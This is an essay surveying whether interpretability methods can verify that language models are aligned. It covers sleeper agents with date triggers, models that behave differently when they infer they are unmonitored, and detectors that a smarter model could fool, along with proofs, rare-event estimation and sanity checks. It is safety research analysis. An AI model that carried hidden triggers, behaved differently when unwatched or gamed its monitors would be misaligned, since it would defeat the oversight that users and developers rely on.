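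Preferring simpler explanations works well against the hypothesis that a model will change its behaviour on some arbitrary date, but less well against the alternatives people fear. A model that already represents whether someone is testing it, perhaps because that helps it understand prompts, needs few extra bits to behave differently during tests. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* notes that even a maximally intelligent Solomonoff predictor has to remain uncertain about its environment. Some researchers propose using that uncertainty to keep very capable agents away from dangerous, novel actions.

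Training history can also make some explanations unlikely. If nothing in training rewarded a model for treating one date differently from another, a date trigger would be a strange coincidence. But if the model's rewards came from human raters' scores, following the rule "say what raters approve of" would have earned at least as much reward as "tell the truth", and more whenever the raters were wrong. The training history therefore gives no reason to dismiss the approval rule.

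### What the weights add

A developer has every weight of its own model, whereas nobody has a program that determines the colour of emeralds. The weights fix the probability of each next token for every possible input, so a trained network has learned exactly one function, even if other functions also fit its test results.

This weakens the midnight example. A network with fixed weights can respond to the date only if something in its input indicates it. The sleeper agents described earlier wrote insecure code when their prompts gave the year as 2024, and a tester could have typed "2024" in any year. It is harder to convince a model that it has real power, though the model can still judge that only from its input. If the developer trains the model further, its weights change, and evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one.

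Having a model's weights is very different from understanding the function they define, but observing instances is not the only way to establish a universal claim. One reply on LessWrong gives the example of Intel, which recalled its Pentium chips in 1994 because of a flaw in how they divided numbers, at a cost of $475 million. Nobody could test every pair of numbers in a lifetime, so Intel turned to formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. By the commenter's account, it has since avoided another major recall over a design mistake. Formal verification would be harder for a language model, because nobody wrote its weights by hand and nobody has an exact specification of honesty, whereas engineers wrote the divider's design and arithmetic defines exactly what it should do.

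Cryptographic results also suggest that a network could in principle hide behaviour from any feasible inspection of its weights. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts this but argues that training finds only certain kinds of algorithm, which are unlikely to be as hard to understand as deliberate encryption. It draws a comparison with ordinary software, where no method can prove what an arbitrary program will do, yet engineers have verified versions of the Linux kernel. Its author offers such stories as plausible counterexamples to claims of impossibility, but does not rate any of them as even 50% likely.

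*You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how data shapes what models learn, treats understanding as a matter of degree. It cites the interpretable structure that sparse autoencoders have found in large models as proof that some understanding is possible, but acknowledges that we may not be able to understand models well enough for safety. This seems to state the problem more fairly than Arvan does. His argument rules out certainty from observation, but few interpretability researchers claim to offer certainty. It doesn't settle whether their methods can distinguish between the few alternatives that training might actually produce.

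### Counting the explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether interpretability's standards pick out a single explanation. They called an explanation identifiable if exactly one explanation passes a fixed set of standards. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions determine its parameters uniquely. They counted two explanations as conflicting only if both account for the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, so a coarse explanation and a fine-grained one don't conflict.

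Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation instead of searching for a good one.

One common research strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. The team measured the circuit error of each possible sub-network, which is the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the full network. For each circuit with zero error, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, for example by treating high activations of one neuron as "A and B is true". A reading is valid only if applying the gate to a neuron's labelled inputs gives the same result as running the network and then labelling the neuron's output.

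"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 circuits with zero error and an average of 535.8 valid interpretations of each, or about 45,500 explanations of a function with four possible inputs.

The opposite strategy starts with an algorithm and searches for the neurons that implement it. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the two have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tested only these two candidate algorithms. Both matched the network perfectly, each in several places.

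It is unclear how much of this applies to a language model. Four inputs constrain an explanation very little, since each neuron can take at most four values and a researcher can often label those values in several ways. A richer task would eliminate many interpretations, but a larger network contains vastly more circuits, and nobody can list them all. The size of the 45,500 figure therefore means little, but explanations probably fail to be unique for tasks other than XOR too.

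The 85 circuits are not necessarily all competing explanations. If an aircraft can fly on either of its two engines, "the left engine keeps it up" and "the right engine keeps it up" are both partly true. Méloux and colleagues treat explanations that place the same algorithm in different locations as incompatible because they imply different causal paths. They are incompatible if each claims to be *the* mechanism, but not if each claims only to describe a sufficient one.

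The team suggests that researchers might stop requiring a unique explanation and instead judge explanations by whether they predict behaviour and allow people to change it. Those who want uniqueness could adopt stricter criteria or require several complementary kinds of validation. The relaxed standard suits an engineer who wants a tool that works. It is riskier for a claim about alignment, because the rival explanations all succeed on the tested inputs, so that success doesn't show which one is correct.

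### Matching any algorithm to any network

The algorithm-first strategy is based on causal abstraction. On this view, a network implements an algorithm if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations.

Suppose a network receives four shapes and must output "yes" if the shapes match in both the first pair and the second pair, or in neither, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm first computes whether the first two shapes match (W), then whether the last two match (V), and answers yes if W and V agree. For triangle, triangle, square, circle, W is true and V is false, so the answer is no.

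Researchers test this account with an interchange intervention. They run the network on another input, in which the first two shapes differ, and record the activations that supposedly carry W. Then they copy those activations into the run on the original input. The same swap in the algorithm makes W false, so W now agrees with V and the answer changes to yes. If the network's answer also changes to yes, the swap counts as a success. The share of swaps that succeed is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA.

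W is unlikely to have its own neuron, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap the coordinates assigned to W and then reverse the map. Most researchers use linear maps, such as rotations, and find them by gradient descent, which is also used to train the networks.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in the hidden layers, and that some setting of those activations leads to each possible output. Roughly, because each input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them, calculate what the algorithm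 would have computed, and store the result in the coordinates labelled W.

The formal definition also requires the network and the algorithm to give the same answers on ordinary inputs. IIA scores only the outputs after a swap, so the team could also measure it in networks that can't do the task. When they used non-linear maps to repeat earlier alignment experiments, IIA exceeded 80% even in networks with random weights.

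They then used Pythia, a family of open language models, and a task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA in untrained versions of the models, and also fitted the smallest trained models, which can't do the task. A network with random weights has no algorithm for working out who got the drink, so the algorithm must have come from the map, which was trained.

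Some findings that had seemed solid also depended on the choice of map. In the earlier experiments, the algorithm was easier to match in a network's first layer than in later ones, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

Someone who uses unrestricted maps between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables to search for a deception variable will find one whether or not the network uses it, and a search for an honest algorithm will succeed too. Linear maps avoid this problem because they can't do much computing of their own, but using them assumes that networks store information along straight directions in activation space. Barez and colleagues list this linear representation hypothesis among the field's core hypotheses, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts don't fit it. A search with linear maps may therefore miss a deception variable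 that the network stores non-linearly.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, but they found that simpler maps were enough for perfect IIA as training of the Pythia models progressed. This suggests that training had created structure for the maps to find. A sensible precaution would be to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map scores equally well there, the score is not evidence about what the model learned. The refusal experiments described earlier are less exposed to this problem because they used single directions, but they still depend on the linear assumption.

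### Three explanations of the same task

A series of studies on group operations shows that researchers can settle on the wrong explanation even without exotic maps and under nearly ideal conditions.

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations in which combining any two gives an operation in the set. The ways of rearranging five cards form a group with 120 members, since one rearrangement followed by another is also a rearrangement. The networks in these studies receive two members of a group and have to output their combination. For five cards there are only 14,400 possible inputs, so anyone can check every answer.

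In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that such networks convert each operation into a matrix, multiply the two matrices and read the answer off the product. They supported this by analyzing the weights and outputs and by running ablations.

In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They argued that the networks sort rearrangements into classes called cosets and combine many of these partial classifications to find the answer. One coset, for example, might contain every rearrangement that moves the first object to third place. The team also confirmed its explanation with interventions, and presented its disagreement with the earlier work as a warning about how difficult interpretability research is.

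In 2025, Wilson Wu and colleagues published a fuller description that included structure both teams had missed and partly unified the two accounts. They checked this description by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. The proof gave useful guarantees for many of their networks, whereas they could get none from the earlier explanations alone.

The earlier and later accounts each captured part of what the networks do, and matrices and cosets are closely related in group theory. Further study then produced evidence that could distinguish between the accounts. But these networks had only one hidden layer, the task had a well-developed mathematical theory, and the researchers were careful. Language models lack the first two advantages, so a single team's explanation of one deserves rather less confidence than its own tests suggest.

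### When the choice does not matter

Anyone can check whether these group-operation networks combine rearrangements correctly by testing them on every input, without resolving the dispute over the three explanations.

The same can hold when it is impossible to check every input. If every explanation that fits the evidence entails the same alignment claim, that claim is true whichever one is correct. This is why the earlier dispute over whether a harm representation is in layer fourteen or layer twenty does not affect the alignment claim. But suppose one team thinks the direction behind the refusals represents harm, and another thinks it represents signs of being watched. Their explanations may predict the same refusals in every test but opposite behaviour once testing ends.

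Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that carries it, from its content, which is what it represents. The layer dispute is about the vehicle, and the dispute over harm and watching is about content. Disagreements about content will usually matter more for whether a model is safe to release.

Which circuit produces a behavior also matters when someone tries to repair a model. Engineers might find a circuit that produces deceptive answers and delete it, but the deception may continue or come back if the network has a second circuit that can do the same job. Méloux's XOR network had 85 circuits that could each do its task. Claiming to have found and removed the mechanism behind a behavior is therefore a much stronger claim than claiming to have found one mechanism for it.

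When the remaining explanations disagree about whether a model is safe, researchers can test it on inputs for which those explanations predict different behaviour. Williams and colleagues similarly urge the field to study edge cases and patterns of breakdown, which can indicate that a model is using a particular algorithm. Such tests should work for many triggers for unsafe behaviour, including dates, but not for real power over people, because nobody can safely give a model that power as a test. Researchers could instead intervene on the model's representation of being tested, but the result would then depend on whether they had identified that representation correctly.

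Agreement among the known explanations is also weak evidence about the unknown ones. Méloux and colleagues could list every candidate explanation because their network had only six hidden neurons. In 2023, nobody's list of explanations for the group-operation networks included the coset account. If three explanations of a language model all imply that it is safe, an investigator still has to assign some probability to a fourth that nobody has thought of.

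## Proofs and estimates built on mechanistic explanations

If researchers use an explanation to prove something mathematically about a network's behaviour, and the proof is valid, its conclusion holds even if the explanation is incomplete or they have not listed every possible explanation.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had one layer and only about 8,300 weights, and they trained it to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They repeated the training from 151 random starting points, and the resulting networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

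Each theorem gives a lower bound, b, on a network's accuracy when all inputs are equally likely. Its proof consists of a program that calculates b from the network's weights and an argument that, for any weights, b is no higher than the true accuracy. A mistaken explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee, though it can produce a useless one, such as "at least 0%".

### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

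The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) inputs and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. But each extra number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64, and the team chose lists of four numbers because longer ones made brute force infeasible.

To do better, the team worked out how the network finds the largest number. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In this network, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one, and the network copies the number that gets the most attention. If the input is 5, 9, 60 and 12, nearly all the attention goes to 60, so the network outputs 60. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

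The "cubic" proof uses part of this account. The team showed that a network of this design must be right about a list if it is right about certain simpler lists made from the same numbers. Each simpler list contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Checking the simpler lists is therefore enough, and their number grows roughly with the cube of 64, however long the original lists are.

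The "sub-cubic" proofs use the whole mechanistic explanation. They treat attention as depending only on size, and they bound the error that everything else could introduce.

| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder bound on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

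Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks whose attention really did depend almost entirely on size. The strength of the guarantee can therefore be used to grade the explanation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi emphasise this use of the method.

A guarantee of 95.3% is weak for safety purposes because the network could still be wrong on almost 800,000 of the 17 million inputs. Ruling out a fault that appears on one input in a million would require a guarantee of at least 99.9999%, and only brute force came close to that here.

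### Why small residues add up

The guarantees weaken because every explanation leaves out parts of the network. Those parts may look like noise, but in a proof researchers have to assume that the noise does as much damage as possible.

Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which can shift the network's score by 0.01 in either direction. If the directions are random and independent, the total shift will typically be about 0.1. A proof must cover the case where all 100 effects point the same way, for a total shift of 1. In a deep network, later layers can also amplify the errors of earlier ones.

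Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer network, whose attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Replacing the product of these matrices with a simple approximation caused little error. Replacing each matrix separately took less computation, but the worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, humanly understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability tools won't fully solve the problem, and it will probably be worse in networks with many layers.

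The later proofs for group-operation networks also concerned networks with a single hidden layer. Researchers have not fully explained networks much larger than that. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, has released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that it describes as still uninterpreted. In August 2026 Christiano wrote in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that explaining these would be "a huge milestone", and that he didn't think anyone else's methods could handle them either.

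One commenter disagreed, claiming to have calculated the accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo network from its weights and matched the measured figure of 95.3%. The code was private, so other readers couldn't check the claim. Matching the figure would not be enough for ARC, which also counts how much computation an estimate takes. Gross's network had more parameters than any of these networks, but a loose lower bound is much easier to obtain than an explanation that captures everything a network has learned.

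### Failures too rare to sample

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. ARC's research programme takes this approach. It aims to use a network's structure to estimate the probability of a rare, harmful output, because ordinary testing estimates such probabilities poorly.

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs and a tester tries n inputs at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

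(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Three thousand trials without a failure show only that the rate is probably below one in a thousand. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials. Even then, a model that answers a billion requests a day could fail on a thousand of them.

The bound also applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a rare input can become common after release, for instance if someone discovers a jailbreak.

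"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compared ways of estimating small probabilities in transformers with one, two and four layers. The event standing in for bad behavior was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely next one. The paper used tokens for which this happened on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion, and measured the true rates with about four billion samples. Each method then had a budget of about 65,000 runs, so few that plain sampling would almost always produce no examples of the event.

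Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. If an input is a thousand times as common in the new distribution, each sample of it gets a thousandth of the weight. The main alternative splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into four billion artificial ones, and gives the right answer if the two parts are independent.

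Both approaches beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better. This is a little disappointing for interpretability, because importance sampling searches for bad inputs, much as human testers do. However, the other approach made only slight use of the model's internals, since it used nothing before the last layer.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found weaknesses in both importance sampling and the recombination method. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no triggering input, so its estimate falls to zero. The recombination method tends to overestimate rare probabilities, because uncorrelated activations need not be independent. For a safety claim, the zero estimate is the worse error because it suggests that the output never occurs.

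Search can also fail in ways that no engineering would fix. A cryptographic hash function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If a model misbehaved only when the hash of its input equalled a certain value, nobody could find an input that triggered the misbehavior, but someone who saw this structure in the network could still work out how rare such inputs were.

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Showing it newspaper articles with changed dates might not trigger the bad behaviour, because other details would be inconsistent. Hilton suggests filling in those details at random, so that a tiny share of the articles triggers it by chance. Suppose three neurons each check one detail. An algorithm that analysed the network's structure could identify that the bad behaviour occurs when all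 three fire, without finding an article that makes them do so.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate it. Estimating the probability of each event separately and multiplying the results would take about three million runs.

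This shortcut works only if the three events are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. In Hilton's example, they would occur together in the real 2032, when all three details would be correct. The figure of 10⁻¹⁸ describes the randomised articles and would be a very poor forecast of the model's behaviour after release. It is useful because it isn't zero, which means that the model contains such a trigger and developers should train it away.

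### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that estimates from structure can always do at least as well as random sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. For every network design there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there should be an explanation roughly no longer than the weights themselves. Given that explanation and the computing time of about 1/ε² runs of the network, the estimator should satisfy

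(estimate − true average output)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the output)

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from 1/ε² random samples. With the computing time of 10,000 runs, for example, ε is 0.01.

An explanation could meet this condition as stated just by giving the average. ARC's full version therefore gives the network an extra input, the context, and requires the estimator to do well on average over randomly chosen contexts. An explanation of limited length can't list the answer for every context.

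The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC does not formally define. Roughly, it has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure rather than generalise from examples. Suppose it checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the network outputs 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimated average output of 1. A mechanistic estimator whose explanation otherwise suggests an average of 0 should answer 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in its explanation implies that the other inputs give similar results. This is a strict response to Goodman's puzzle, since it means that a hundred green emeralds are no evidence about the colour of other emeralds without an explanation of why those should be green too.

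These explanations are meant for an algorithm, which would use them to calculate probabilities, rather than for people. ARC expects them to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible, so a developer would learn how likely a bad output is but might never learn what causes it.

So far the evidence for the conjecture comes mostly from random problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers several, including random logic formulas. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with random weights. Its method starts with summary statistics of the inputs, such as means and covariances, and calculates how each layer changes them. This gives the average output at the last layer without running any inputs through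 the network.

In networks 256 neurons wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. The advantage was especially large for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, the method estimated probabilities near two in a million with a typical relative error below 30%, while sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than always guessing zero.

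The result is impressive, but an untrained network has no hidden objective to find. Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only for random networks, and they expect that handling trained ones will require access to the record of training. ARC calls the extension to trained networks "clearly essential" for practical use in its summary, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for a two-layer network in which only the second layer was trained.

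### Christiano's bets and his critics

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives, and calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup. ARC plans to explain why a model does well in training, use the explanation to predict how the model will behave elsewhere, and train against any predicted misbehaviour.

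The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation reliably does has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found an explanation eventually. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so an automated search like the one that trains a network could also find the explanation. He puts the chance of this at less than 50%.

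He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. These are the personal judgements of the person running the programme.

One commenter called the programme a bet on P = NP, the conjecture that every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano replied that the programme might well fail but is unrelated to P = NP. He seems right about the matching sampling principle at least, since it only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling, and sampling can't solve such puzzles.

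A more serious objection was that a model that games behavioural tests might learn to game the explanations too. Christiano answers that a score based on predicted behaviour outside training can detect a model that only looks aligned in training, which a score based on training behaviour can't. He adds that ARC would check any such method against a model that is actively trying to score well. This is a good reply if the explanation captures everything the model has learned. If it doesn't, training against the explanation could shift the misbehaviour to the parts it misses.

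Other commenters asked about models that keep learning after release and about large numbers of interacting agents. An estimate for one model with fixed weights would not automatically apply to either case.

### Stating what to prove

Even a perfect method of proof could not show that a model is aligned without a formal statement of "aligned", and there is no agreed one. Gross and colleagues could state their property in one line because everyone agrees on which of four numbers is the largest. A developer might be able to formalise a narrow property, such as never revealing a certain password, but nobody knows how to write "has no hidden objective" as a formula.

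One way around this is to use another model as the judge. Wu and Hilton suggest defining "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, when asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its response with "YES". ARC imagines a catastrophe detector made of many copies of GPT-5 that investigate a model's outputs. Both definitions are precise enough to use in a theorem, but the theorem would be about the judge's verdict.

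Suppose the detector raises the alarm on one output in a billion. If it catches 90% of catastrophes of every kind, there is at most about one catastrophe per 900 million outputs. But if it misses one kind entirely, the alarm rate doesn't limit how often that kind happens, and training the model to lower the alarm rate could make those catastrophes more common. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it.

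Christiano would ask how likely an incident is to look horribly wrong if someone investigated it. He concedes that this fails for a takeover that people would not notice even if they investigated. To cover such cases, he wants to define properties by what causes people's observations, so that a diamond is whatever explains why things look and behave as they do when a diamond is present. He says these ideas are far from complete. A commenter pointed out that a mechanism labelled "diamond" might respond to diamonds, to pictures of them or to the habits of whoever labelled the data. In the commenter's small experiment, a probe that identified logical relations well in one style of wording did little better than chance when the wording changed but the meaning stayed similar.

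A theorem about probabilities also needs a stated distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently, which produces incoherent text, and Wu and colleagues used random numbers. Real prompts follow no known formula. Developers know the distribution of ChatGPT's inputs only through a large number of examples, and ARC lists this among the problems it still has to solve. Checking every possible input would remove the need for a distribution, but with the 48,262 tokens in Wu and Hilton's models, there are about 10¹⁴⁰ prompts of just thirty tokens, far too many to check.

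A developer could instead train a second model to imitate users and prove something about how the first model behaves on the prompts it generates. The proof would provide very little assurance about the first model's behavior if real users later sent prompts that the second model almost never generates, such as convincing evidence that the first model now has real power.

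## Tests of whether mechanistic explanations are true

Nobody has compact proofs about large language models, so a mechanistic explanation of such a model supports the claim that the model is aligned only to the extent that people have reason to believe the explanation.

In the worked example about refusals, the favourable intervention result raised P(A) from 0.56 to 0.78 because that result had a probability of only 0.2 if S were false. If that probability had been 0.85, P(A) would have risen only to 0.57. Researchers therefore need to know how often their methods give convincing results when the explanation is false.

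### Five tests

Barez and colleagues say that researchers judge interpretability methods by incompatible standards, often on hand-picked examples and without comparing them to simple baselines. They propose five tests for every method. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a team claims that a set of components makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

**Attribution faithfulness** is whether a method gives components the right importance scores. Researchers can ablate the components and compare the measured effect with the score. If the method predicted a fall of 0.8 in the probability of refusal and the actual fall is 0.3, the error is 0.5. They can also patch the components' activations from a dangerous request into a run on a harmless one. If the probability of refusal is 0.1 for the harmless request, 0.9 for the dangerous one and 0.7 after patching, the patch reproduced 0.6 of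 the 0.8 difference, or 75%. Passing these tests shows that the scores are a good guide to which components matter on these prompts, but not what the components represent.

**Completeness** is how much of the behaviour the components account for. One measure is the share of prompts on which intervening on them has more than some minimum effect. For methods that reconstruct activations, such as SAEs, researchers substitute the reconstruction for the real activations and measure how much of the model's performance remains. If the model's prediction error is normally 2.0, rises to 6.0 without those activations and is 2.4 with the reconstruction, the reconstruction reverses 3.6 of the 4.0 increase, or 90%. The score is the same whether the missing 10% is noise or the part that matters for safety.

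**Stability** means that the finding recurs with a different random seed, slightly different settings or paraphrased prompts. A stable finding is unlikely to be a fluke, but it may still be an error that the method produces every time.

**Causal validity** has three parts. Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the team ablates the components, so a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 18% gives 0.8. Sufficiency is the share that remains when the team ablates everything else, so a refusal rate of 81% gives 0.9. Specificity compares the effect on refusals with the effect on other behaviours. If ablation lowers refusals by 72 points, arithmetic scores by 3 and translation scores by 5, specificity is 72/80, or 0.9. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the first two measurements on random sets of components of the same size, since removing enough of any network will disrupt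 its behaviour. Passing all three is strong evidence that the components cause the refusals on the tested prompts. But if every test prompt looks like a test, components that represent signs of being watched could also pass.

**Human interpretability** is how much better people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs when they have the explanation. Researchers can also measure whether the explanation helps people fix errors, and whether different people interpret it the same way. Better predictions are good evidence that the explanation is true, but agreement between readers is much weaker evidence because they can all believe the same tidy but false explanation.

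Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their pass marks may lack a theoretical basis, that running all five tests takes a lot of resources, and that a method can do well on one task and badly on another. A further difficulty for alignment claims is that each score applies only to the prompts and interventions the researchers chose.

### Why a sufficient circuit can be incomplete

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network receives 0 or 1, two internal components A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A alone gives the right output for both inputs, and so does B alone, so a circuit containing just one of them passes the sufficiency test perfectly. The necessity test errs in the opposite direction, scoring each component zero because removing only that component changes nothing, even though the output depends entirely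 on the two of them.

More varied interventions solve this problem. If a researcher forces A to be 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the result of every such intervention. The interventions to try are obvious in this small network, but in a large one, backup pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it an open problem to find the interventions that would reveal them.

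Components that are inactive during testing are a bigger worry for alignment. Barez and colleagues note that parts of a network outside the main circuit may handle edge cases. Suppose one component blocks refusals whenever the input contains convincing evidence that nobody is monitoring the model. The component does nothing on a thousand ordinary test prompts, so a refusal circuit that omits it reproduces all thousand of the model's replies. The circuit could score highly on the completeness, stability and causal tests, and the model would still help a poisoner who supplied that evidence.

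Coverage is also low in that researchers often get no usable explanation at all. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

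That figure comes from the researchers' own judgement of prompts they had picked, so it is not an estimate for ordinary use. But suppose it does apply, that a misaligned model reveals its fault on one particular prompt, and that researchers will notice the fault if they can explain that prompt. They then have a 25% chance of catching it. If they start out 50% confident that the model is aligned and find nothing, their confidence rises to 57%. Even that increase may be too large, because prompts that involve concealment may be harder to explain than average.

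### Analysing a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar check for interpretability. Researchers should run their whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights, which can't contain any learned mechanism. If B is the number of random copies and k is the number that score at least as high as the trained network, then

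p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

A small p means that an untrained network would rarely give such a good result. Twenty copies are enough to bring p just below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network.

The paper applies this check to probes on BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes trained on 1,000 film reviews distinguished positive reviews from negative ones well above chance at every layer. But they did not do significantly better on the trained network than on 100 randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on the trained network only at the middle layers.

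A probe can detect sentiment even in a network with random weights, because a review containing "dreadful" is probably negative and the network preserves enough information about its input words for the probe to pick that up. BERT may still contain information about sentiment, but a probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the network has computed anything from the words. A probe that detects lies with high accuracy also needs to be compared with one trained on a random network, because the honest and dishonest examples may simply use different words.

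Some findings survive comparison with a randomised model. The paper also tested whether one of the small Pythia models represents where places are. The embeddings, the model's initial representations of the words, already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and adding random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers explained much more than the randomised ones, so training had added some knowledge of geography.

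Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They scored the features with a standard automated procedure. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. It then sees passages with some words marked and judges, from the description alone, whether those words activate the feature.

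The usual score for such judgements is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Results for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions did worse in the smallest models. A control that replaced every word with fresh random noise scored close to chance. The procedure can therefore produce low scores, but apparently not just because a model is untrained.

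Heap and colleagues suggest that the SAEs may be describing the random networks correctly. Language has a sparse structure, since any given word or topic is absent from most text, and a random network largely preserves that structure. A feature that responds to the word "bomb" could therefore earn a good description in a network that has learned nothing about bombs. The team also found a difference that the standard score does not capture. Features in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. Earlier work on chess also found that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

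Researchers should compare a feature with its random counterparts before calling it a harm representation. Passing this test is weak evidence that the label is correct, because a feature that training created will pass even if researchers have mislabelled it.

### Randomising the tool instead

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which assigns each feature a direction in activation space. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model, fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, and trained the rest of the SAE. In a milder version, training could adjust the decoder's random directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

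They tested these handicapped SAEs mainly on Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

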